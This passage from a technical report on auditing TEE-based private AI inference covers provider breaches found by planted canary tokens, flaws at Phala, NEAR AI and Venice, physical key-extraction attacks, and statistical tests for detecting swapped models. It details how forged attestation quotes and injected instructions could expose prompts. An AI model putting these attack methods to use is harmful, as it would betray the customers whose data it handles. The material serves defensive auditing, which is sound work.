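- The client read the firmware's patch level from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could claim to be new. AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key also contains the patch level, and the firmware can't forge AMD's signature. Meta's client now uses the certificate and enforces minimum levels written into its source code.
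- The report contained no timestamp and no random number from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and keys, then posed as a genuine server indefinitely from any computer. Meta now includes a random number from each TLS handshake.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but it may not stop one from relaying to a live machine. Cocos AI lists Meta's system among those affected by the relay attacks that researchers reported in January 2026. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the whole handshake, and gives the exported-authenticators proposal as an example.

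Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly addressed four. It chose to leave the other eight open, all of low or informational severity, and the audit report includes its reason for each. Outsiders still can't easily reproduce the VM images, although Meta has made progress. Meta also had to add controls over which processors to trust, because AMD's design doesn't fully protect against physical attacks.

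According to Trail of Bits, negative testing could have caught many of the issues. A negative test gives the system invalid input, such as an old report or a malformed file, and confirms that the system rejects it. Developers who test only with valid evidence won't notice if the system accepts invalid evidence too.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, looked for people who were already reading prompts, whereas an audit finds faults that somebody might exploit. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. These planted secrets are called canary tokens. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any login attempt with one meant that someone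 had read the prompt containing it.

Moore (2026) reported breaches at three AI providers, the earliest dating from mid-July (*Three breaches, endless leaks*). None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. They were processing real customers' requests alongside prompts in which Dragos had planted secrets, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

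The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short windows in late October, an attacker took every request the researchers sent to one provider. These included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. If a customer had encrypted a prompt to a key inside a TEE, an attacker in that position would get only ciphertext.

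Some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts after answering. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Sellers on an AI marketplace also obtained customer data without a break-in. They offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. One router forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. The team also traced about 2,000 network paths and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. For the translation firm, these would make the claim about settings false even if the weights were right.

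Dragos reports that the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed similar behaviour on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. The company says it has disabled this on the forwarding paths it has confirmed, and that it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

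OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the aggregator's response on 22 November. OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method for regular use and checking network paths for hidden forwarding.

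As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Miller writes that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a post by Jordan Nanos, who writes for the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenRouter links to notices from Phala, Novita and Together, but doesn't say whether it removed any of these companies. The three it removed may also not be the three that Dragos found breached.

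### Phala's developer mode and an unprotected control panel

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but according to Miller, the server that attackers breached was running in a developer bypass mode. The attackers also had to get through systems outside the TEE, which they did through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in such a mode.

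In May, *Is private inference real yet?*, the site that tests attested services every day, found that the models Phala hosted itself and sold through its RedPill service ran on a developer version of the operating system. This version included remote login, and a start-up script gave administrator access to anyone holding a key that the operator supplied. The script was part of the measured configuration, so the evidence accurately described a machine that Phala's staff could enter. A client could have protected itself only by knowing what the measured script did and refusing the machine. The site noted that switching to the production version would remove the login, and that Phala hadn't switched.

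The developer version that the site found in May may not be the same as the bypass mode in November. A client has little protection from such settings if it checks only that the quote is valid and not that the configuration is a production one. Phala's newer rule requires a verified TEE for every model at its main address, but this helps only if the verification also rejects developer images and bypass modes.

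Phala lost most of its traffic because of the breach. According to Miller, OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but stopped after 11 November.

Earlier in the year, an attacker had also broken into Phala's service for renting out confidential VMs. Some functions for changing a VM didn't check whether the user owned it. The attacker used one of these functions to replace the start-up script on other customers' VMs with a script that copied their secrets to a server the attacker controlled, as Phala (2026) explained in a follow-up. Saving the change restarted the VM, which ran the script.

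Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) dates the earliest confirmed activity to the evening of 31 May, about 17 hours before the company patched the fault. Phala then undid the changes, banned the accounts involved and told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

The incident didn't affect machines that received their keys through a system with approvals on a public blockchain. This is probably because the new script changed the measurement and nobody had approved the new value, so a machine running the script would not have received its keys. If so, the measurement also changed on the affected machines, but nothing acted on the change.

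### A flaw inside NEAR AI's TEE

The November breach at NEAR AI is more troubling for the firm because a customer could have made every check and still been exposed. NEAR AI (2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source serving engine it uses, to run code on one inference server. SGLang ran inside the TEE, where prompts are in plain text, so on 8 November the attacker could have seen any request the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

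Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November and traces it to SGLang's interface for replacing a model's weights while the server runs. The interface can run code contained in the data it receives, so the operator is supposed to protect it with an administrator password. NEAR AI's configuration files never set one. NEAR AI's proxy should still have blocked outside requests to the interface, but a second flaw, in the proxy, let one through.

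During those days, the machine was genuine and running the approved image. NEAR AI's report doesn't mention changed weights. But an attacker able to run code inside the serving engine could have changed the weights or the answers without altering the recorded weights digest.

The attacker moved from the inference server to systems outside the TEE. These held the names and email addresses of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older platform. Two customers' access keys were exposed in logs. NEAR AI patched SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It says it now analyses the serving software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

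The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reported on 10 November that NEAR AI hadn't named the affected versions of SGLang, which other providers also run, or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the breached server. NEAR AI also hadn't said whether that server handled any chats from the browser maker Brave, which runs some of its assistant's chats on NEAR AI's TEEs.

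### A replaceable key at Venice

Venice resells models that run in TEEs at NEAR AI and Phala, and offers end-to-end encryption between the customer and the TEE. The customer's program encrypts the prompt with the attested key. It also sends its own public key, which the software in the TEE uses to encrypt the answer.

A security researcher known as KTibow found in November 2026 that this response key travels in a header outside the encrypted part of the request. According to Miller, Venice's server rewrites the header on every request. A Venice insider, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction into a conversation to expose its contents.

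The usual checks would have passed here, because the machine was genuine, it ran the published code, and the customer had encrypted the prompt to the right key. But the software in the TEE could not check whose response key it had received. An attacker who can decrypt an answer can also replace it before passing it on, unless the customer checks a signature made inside the TEE, so the fault threatens the answer's integrity as well as its secrecy.

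NEAR AI designed this request format, and Phala still supports it for older clients. The client can close such a gap by putting its response key inside the encrypted prompt, where a gateway can't change it without making decryption fail.

### Reviewers who missed the faults

Volunteers had examined both NEAR AI's and Venice's services before these faults came to light. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control interfaces required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy shielded them from outside access. It missed that one of the interfaces could run code and that the proxy had a flaw.

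Four volunteer reviews since March missed the fault at Venice, although all four covered the code in question. One was by Miller himself, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice. Miller describes the usual method as collecting the attestation evidence and looking for places where the host could change what runs without the evidence showing it. The response key is easy to miss this way, because replacing it doesn't change what runs in the TEE.

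Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which the company zkSecurity carried out in 2025. It covered dstack, the software on which NEAR AI and Phala build their services. He knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting faults) that covers this software. Volunteers therefore do most of the checking.

Miller also publishes scores for providers on *Is private inference real yet?*. A program collects each service's evidence every day and runs automated checks, such as whether the quote contains the nonce and whether it covers the encryption key. The site then gives a broader verdict that also considers back doors, governance and whether customers can see software changes. Stage 1 is better than Stage 0. These were the verdicts in May 2026:

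| Service | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client | Stage 1 | Software changes are public, and the client refuses any that nobody has reviewed |
| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | None of the settings that the operator controls affects the path of a prompt |
| Phala's models, through RedPill | Stage 0 | Developer images with remote login for the operator |
| Chutes' models, through RedPill | Stage 0 | The evidence covers neither the GPU nor the software configuration |
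| Venice | Between 0 and 1 | Depends on which company's TEE runs the model |

The site was right to warn about Phala, but its verdict on NEAR AI gave no warning of the breach six months later. A Stage 1 verdict means that the operator would have trouble secretly changing the service. The site doesn't test for software flaws that an outsider could exploit, so a Stage 1 service may still have them.

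Only one of the 22 entries, Venice's GLM-5, passed every automated check that applied to it. KTibow later found the replaceable key in that same service. Many of the other entries failed for ordinary reasons, such as timeouts or models that were no longer available. The site warns that passing doesn't prove end-to-end privacy. The site also relied on a checking program from Phala that read the signed tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures, so a forged token could have passed.

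### A checklist for an auditor

Attackers have exploited the kinds of fault in items 1 to 4, so an auditor with limited time should start with those. Reviewers found the faults in items 5 to 7 before attackers did.

1. Confirm that every production request reaches a TEE in its production configuration. Look for developer images, bypass modes and spare servers, and check that the service refuses requests when attestation fails. At Phala, the protection existed but the breached server wasn't using it.
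2. List every interface that accepts input from outside the TEE, and try to reach each one. Interfaces for administration and for replacing weights need their own passwords, even behind a proxy. For a customer who cares about the model's identity, this also determines whether the weights digest stays accurate after loading.
3. Find out who can change the configuration and what happens when they do. The change should produce a new measurement, and something should refuse to release keys or send prompts until somebody approves it.
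4. Examine the systems around the TEE, including dashboards, logs and old products. At Phala they gave attackers a way in, and at NEAR AI they held data that the attacker could reach from the inference server.
5. List everything that the VM reads after its measurement, or that the measurement leaves out. The developer should either measure each item or treat it as hostile, as Trail of Bits advises.
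6. Check what travels outside the encryption in both directions. The response key, the model's name and the settings all need protection from the gateway.
7. Give the client bad evidence: an old report, a false patch level, a token with an invalid signature, no GPU report, and an approved image with the wrong model. It should refuse all of them before sending a prompt.
8. Plant canary tokens and keep doing so after the audit, since none of the three providers in the Dragos study detected its own breach.

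Canary tokens can show only that someone has read a prompt and used its contents, not that a provider has answered with cheaper weights. To verify which model answered, an auditor needs the weights digest and the checks on how the server loads and replaces weights.

### How much it settles that the hardware held

None of these reports describes an attacker breaking the memory encryption or forging an attestation quote. Trail of Bits concludes that WhatsApp's problems came from implementation and deployment, not from a fundamental flaw in the TEE model. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE. Miller says that the TEE worked as intended at NEAR AI.

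This is a fair defence of the hardware. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can patch a serving engine or a configuration file in days, while a flaw in a chip may last as long as the chip. Attestation also helped outsiders find the mistake. NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations so that customers can check what is running, which is how teemoon could see that the password was missing. An ordinary provider could have made the same mistake without publishing anything that revealed it.

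For a customer, though, the distinction between the hardware and everything else doesn't help much. If a VM opens its own memory to a false device, the contract leaks even though the memory encryption works as designed. The firm is paying for a particular model to translate the clause without anyone else reading it, which requires the software, the configuration and the client to work too.

These cases also do not show that TEE services are safer in practice. Miller points out that such providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day, yet one of the three providers that OpenRouter apparently removed sells only TEE-based inference. One company is far too small a sample to show that these services are worse, but it is a reason not to assume that the hardware makes up for careless operation.

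The evidence that the hardware resisted attack is also limited by what people checked. The volunteers read code and attestation evidence, and Moore's team could detect a theft only if the thief used what was in the prompt. An operator who extracted a key from a processor in its own building and never used the prompt's contents would not have appeared in any of these reports.

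## Deciding how far to trust the chip and whoever holds it

All of the firm's checks depend on a signing key inside a processor in somebody else's building. Anyone with a copy of that key can sign a quote with any contents on any computer, and its certificate chain will still end at Intel's root.

### What one stolen key is worth

Suppose the reseller owns a TDX server and has extracted its key. The reseller can run the older Qwen3.6-27B on an ordinary machine and use the extracted key to sign a quote that contains the approved image's measurements, a current patch level, debug mode off, the firm's nonce and the reseller's own public key. This quote passes every check on the CPU's evidence. The weights digest doesn't help, because the firm relies on the same signed measurements to know which digest the machine enforces. Receipts don't help either, since the reseller holds the key that signs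 them.

The firm also asks for a GPU report, but the reseller can pass off one from a different computer as its own, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues did with an NVIDIA report in *TEE.fail*. The measured software in the VM would normally prevent this, but a reseller who forges the quote doesn't need to run that software. Without stealing a key from an NVIDIA chip, the researchers got two applications built on dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, to pass NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran outside any TEE.

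A forged quote would also pass a key server's check. If the owner of a closed model releases the weights key to any machine that reports the right measurements, a forged quote would get the key sent to an unprotected computer.

These weaknesses matter more for proving the model's identity than for protecting privacy. A customer concerned about privacy often worries about outsiders or a rogue employee, who would first have to reach the server. Verifying which model answered means checking the provider's own claim, and the provider may have the server in its own building. The provider would also save money on every request it answered with a cheaper model. Flashbots, a company that runs TEE-based services, points out that an attacker trying to steal attestation keys needs to learn only a small number of secret bits. A provider could steal the keys once and then forge evidence for many ordinary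 GPUs.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

Researchers published three physical attacks within about a month. All three require hardware attached to the server's memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access for under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 |
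| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical access for about 15 minutes, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Chuang and colleagues, who bought their equipment second-hand, say earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, names maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers, and says the attack leaves no trace. A provider with its own servers already has the access these attacks need.

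TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it affects the TDX machines that many of them use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers took a key from a fully patched machine and used it to sign a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. Intel's checking software gave this quote its best result, so even a client that followed Intel's advice on strict checking would have accepted it.

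On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential VM, not the chip's own attestation key. This could be just as bad for the translation firm, because the keys that secure the connection to a model server and sign its receipts also sit inside a confidential VM. A thief who has those keys can carry out the relay attacks described earlier.

With Battering RAM, an attacker can read protected memory and also corrupt or replay its encrypted contents (The Hacker News, 2025). A quote could therefore be accurate when the chip signed it but no longer match the memory a minute later.

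After these attacks, a valid quote shows that its signer has access to a key from a genuine processor. To conclude that the approved image is running, the firm also needs reason to believe that nobody has tampered with that processor.

### Whether this counts as a flaw

Intel (2025) writes that its memory encryption doesn't protect against physical attacks of this kind, as it had stated in 2021, and that it won't assign them an entry in the public vulnerability database. It advises anyone relying on a platform to understand how well it is physically protected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

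NVIDIA's documentation, published two months before TEE.fail, is harder to reconcile with this position. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists protection against devices that tap PCIe or DDR memory among the design's goals. NVIDIA can encrypt data that crosses PCIe, but it relies on the CPU makers to protect data in the server's memory from such devices, and they say they don't offer this protection.

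In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the chip makers' defence. He accepts that the attacks require physical access but replies, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the hardware makers expect the operator to provide physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely so that users don't have to trust the operator.

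One reasonable reply, from a reader of Schneier's post, is that TEEs are mainly useful against malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical threat would take tamper-resistant casings like those of dedicated security modules. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025 and goes further. She calls it a bad idea to remove the host from the trusted parties at all, and thinks the technology's purpose is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive.

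Which side is right depends on who has the server. If the reseller rents a machine from Google, an attacker has to get past guards and biometric locks to install such a device, and the job would probably involve several people who might talk, so the chip makers' position is fair. If the machine is in the reseller's own server room, following Intel's advice means trusting the reseller, which the firm hoped to avoid.

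### What a newer GPU changes

Buying newer GPUs doesn't prevent forged CPU quotes. It does affect how much an attacker with physical access can read directly.

Data in the memory of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, is unencrypted but hard to reach, because opening the package may destroy the chip, as Gu and colleagues point out. The connections between GPUs are more exposed. When eight Hopper GPUs work together in protected mode, data crosses NVLink unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that an attacker would need a rare protocol analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board. It describes the design as a deliberate trade of security for speed.

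The Blackwell generation adds hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300 systems. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack for the newer Vera Rubin machines.

Whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory is less clearly documented. Asad and Grunseid describe the memory as encrypted. Verma and Drean (2026), writing for Tinfoil in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say it is not. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories" in passing, without saying which GPUs or which memory they mean. NVIDIA's release notes, the most specific source, state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to and from external memory chips, but the B200's entry does not mention this.

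This suggests that NVIDIA encrypts GPU memory when the memory chips sit outside the package, and relies on the package to protect the B200's memory. A customer should therefore treat data in a B200's memory as unencrypted until NVIDIA documents otherwise. Unencrypted memory would mainly put the secrecy of prompts and weights at risk, since a provider that wants to serve a cheaper model has easier ways to do so than opening a GPU.

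### Revocation and lists of accepted machines

Intel can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and clients that check for revocation will then reject it. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and a provider that extracted a key from its own server won't report it. Requiring a minimum patch level helps against known software flaws but not here, because there is no patch. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that protects better against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects both product lines.

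A client can also accept evidence only from particular processors. The certificate that comes with a TDX quote contains an identifier unique to the processor. Intel signs the certificate, so a thief can't alter the identifier, and every quote forged with a stolen key carries the identifier of the processor the key was stolen from. The client refuses the quote if that processor isn't on its list.

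Meta uses such a list to limit which processors WhatsApp's private AI service trusts, and Phala (2025) responded to TEE.fail by pointing to its accepted processors and verified data centres. *Physical integrity* found that all the blockchain networks that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote.

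Whoever maintains the list has to know where each machine is and that nobody extracted its key before the machine was added. The list also offers little protection if the machines on it belong to the provider that the client is checking.

### Proving which data centre holds the machine

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Suppose the reseller says it rents from Google. Google publishes its firmware images, so the reseller could run the same image on a server at home and produce an ordinary TDX quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

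Google now lets clients check whether a machine is its own. The client takes the processor's identifier from the quote's certificate and looks it up in a public Google registry. Flashbots has added this lookup to its checking software. The lookup works only for TDX. *Physical integrity*, written before the registry appeared, listed Google as the only large cloud provider that didn't state whether a machine was its own.

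On Microsoft's Azure, the virtual TPM's keys have a certificate from Microsoft, which serves the same purpose. Amazon's Nitro, on which AEGIS runs, combines everything in one document that Amazon signs. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access. The customer relies on Amazon for the location and the isolation.

These statements identify the cloud company but don't limit what it can do. *Physical integrity* points out that outsiders can't rebuild Google's firmware from source, and that Google publishes no signed reference values for the ACPI tables. These tables describe the machine's devices, and in WhatsApp's system they could have exposed protected memory. A government could also secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate. This is a greater threat to the contract than to the model's identity, because a government has little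 reason to make the firm use a cheaper model.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a stronger check, data-centre execution assurance, which would make it harder to combine evidence from different machines:

1. The cloud company certifies the TPM chip in a server that it physically controls.
2. The TPM records how the host started, including its hypervisor.
3. The confidential VM's start-up appears both in Intel's registers and in a virtual TPM tied to the physical one.
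4. The client compares the two records and accepts them only if they match and both signatures are valid.

The researchers built a prototype on machines rented from Google without Google's own hypervisor. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for recording software loaded after launch. The design requires trusting the data-centre operator. The researchers argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from attacking its own servers. This seems plausible for Google but much less so for a small hosting company whose largest customer is the reseller.

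Smaller hosts have fewer options. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose supporters include Phala and NEAR AI, sends people to verify that particular machines are under a particular host's control. zkVerify (2025), an alliance member, reports that members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb during the first ceremony. When *Physical integrity* appeared, the alliance had not yet implemented its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, and its public registry couldn't be searched. Inspecting processors one by one will also be slow for a service with thousands of them.

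Intel has published a format in which any host can sign a statement that it controls a given processor. This would let OVH offer the same kind of assurance as Google, but the tools hadn't shipped when *Physical integrity* was written, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. The firm also can't tell from a host's signature whether the host is honest.

### Splitting trust between companies

The firm could try to avoid depending on any single company. NEAR AI has added Intel's online verifier to its own checks, so comparing the two results may reveal an error or a dishonest result from either one. But both check a quote signed with the same processor's key, so a forged quote could pass both.

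A server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU already produces signatures from two makers' chips. The borrowed GPU report showed that these signatures aren't independent, because a forged CPU quote is enough to defeat both.

Using several operators can help verify which model answers, but it makes the contract harder to keep private. *Physical integrity* notes that if several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to expose a different result. However, each additional operator that sees the contract could leak it. The firm could therefore send harmless test sentences to several operators and the contract to only one. Comparing the answers is still difficult because honest servers don't always produce the same text.

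### Who holds the server

The firm should ask the reseller whose machines it uses, and then check the answer. If the firm accepts any valid TDX quote, a reseller that claims to rent from Google can send one forged with a key from its own server. The table assumes that the client runs every available check, and in all three cases the client also has to trust the chip makers.

| The provider | Who can reach the hardware | What the client can check | Who the client must trust |
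|---|---|---|---|
| Rents from a large cloud | The cloud company's staff | Google's registry for TDX machines, or a signature from Microsoft or Amazon | The cloud company, including its staff and firmware. The provider can't forge a quote without a key from one of the cloud's machines |
| Owns its machines | The provider, and the staff of any data centre where it rents space | For a few services, a list of machines that witnesses have inspected | The provider itself, on the claim that the client wanted to verify |
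| Is one of many anonymous hosts | Each host, on its own machine | A list of accepted processors, if somebody has identified the hosts behind them | Without such a list, everyone who might hold a stolen key |

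## Checking model identity by other means

A provider that owns its servers could forge everything a TEE signs, and many providers offer no signed evidence. The translation firm can still compare the translations it receives with what Qwen3.8-27B would have written. It can also ask the provider for other kinds of evidence, from a few kilobytes of the model's internal state to a mathematical proof of the whole computation.

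### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

At a temperature above zero, a model gives different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the provider is running a different model. The firm has to collect many answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, such as one it runs on a rented GPU. It then calculates how often two samples from the same model would differ by at least as much as these do.

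Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy and the provider each answer one prompt twice, and every word is one token:

```
trusted copy   le paiement est dû
               le paiement est exigible
provider       le règlement est dû
               le règlement est exigible
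```

The two trusted answers match in 3 positions, and so do the provider's two. The four pairs that take one answer from each side match in 3, 2, 2 and 3 positions, or 2.5 on average. The difference between the samples is then

3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1

For identical models, this value is zero on average. To judge whether 1 is large, the firm shuffles the four answers into new pairs and repeats the calculation. Two of the three possible splits give 1, because grouping the answers by their last word separates them as well as grouping them by source. The firm therefore can't tell from four answers whether the models differ, even though the provider never wrote "paiement".

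Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In simulations, it detected quantized and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, and detected swaps between close relatives in the Llama family about three-quarters of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. Testing cost less than $1 per endpoint.

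The rank-based uniformity test sends each prompt to the provider only once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The auditor takes the provider's answer and looks up each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the likeliest. An answer with ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 gets a score of 0.52, the average of their logarithms.
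2. The local model answers the same prompt 100 times, and the auditor scores those answers too.
3. If 83 of the 100 local answers have a lower score, the auditor records 0.83 for this prompt.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts.

If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the recorded values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to bunch them. With n values sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, the test measures the unevenness as

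ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

If five prompts gave 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.71 and 0.90, ω² would be 0.02. If they gave 0.70, 0.83, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97, ω² would be 0.86. When the provider runs the same model, ω² exceeds 0.5 less than one time in twenty, so the firm would have good reason to suspect a provider that produced the second set of values.

### Quantized copies, changed settings and recognised tests

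Both tests have trouble detecting when a provider substitutes an 8-bit copy of a model. Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's detection rate over every possible share of substituted requests. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, but about 5% for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which is no better than the false alarm rate. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of 8-bit copies from that of the originals, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks hardly help either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

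A provider can also use a different model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance at detecting the substitution.

Changed settings cause the opposite problem, in which a service running the right weights fails the test. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. With the space restored, the test flagged it 21% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero and comparing the text directly doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts, and no commercial service ever matched their local copy exactly, probably because GPUs and serving software round numbers differently.

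A provider that knows it is being tested can send familiar benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The rank-based test makes this harder because it uses ordinary user prompts and never repeats one, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that goes further and fine-tunes a weak model to imitate the expected fingerprint.

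Token probabilities are better evidence than text. Some services return the probability that the model gave each token it chose, and Cai and colleagues found these values sensitive enough to reveal quantization. However, the values also vary a little between GPUs and software versions, and a provider can stop returning them. A provider could help more by sharing the random seed it uses for sampling. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a shared seed lets the auditor check the particular tokens chosen, whereas the two tests above compare only distributions.

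Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to substitute another model. They consider TEEs the most robust defense against this, and say the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt them. Their case also depends on open-source serving software and a way for customers to check the hashes of the weights.

### Testing a closed model

The firm can't run a closed model itself, but it can buy reference answers from the developer. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and count how often it picks each one. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, were enough to tell the two models apart in nearly all of the 240 pairings they made from 16 current models,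 including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference answers, which the auditor can reuse, cost less than $1.

These pairings were between distinct models, so they don't show that the method can detect a quantized copy. The method is also sensitive to settings. When DeepSeek Flash was instructed to answer in lowercase or in JSON, the method rejected it at least 99% of the time, even though it was the right model. A reseller could also easily recognise 250 requests to pick a colour or a number, a problem Miao and colleagues leave to future work.

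Resellers can also deliver the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for. Many current models let the customer choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and tests of model identity don't check this setting. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) send the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a lower one. If the reseller runs both requests at the lower effort, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, so seven wins in a row for the paid effort would have a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%.

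The test needs no reference model and can finish in as few as 14 requests. In trials on a reseller that the researchers controlled, it wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded services. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model. Some had raised the reasoning effort, which earns them more when customers pay by the token. The test could certify only 20 of 27 models, so a failure alone doesn't prove cheating. A reseller could also pass while serving a cheaper model that reasons harder on request.

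### Unofficial endpoints in published research

Researchers have already published results from services whose models nobody had verified. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code behind academic papers for shadow APIs, their term for unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. By December 2025 they had found 17 of these services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been peer reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

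The team then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that matches answers to the nearest known model. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four of the 11 cases, however, the nearest match was a larger or newer model of the same family. Such a swap would not save the service money, so the tool may have misidentified closely related models in some of these cases.

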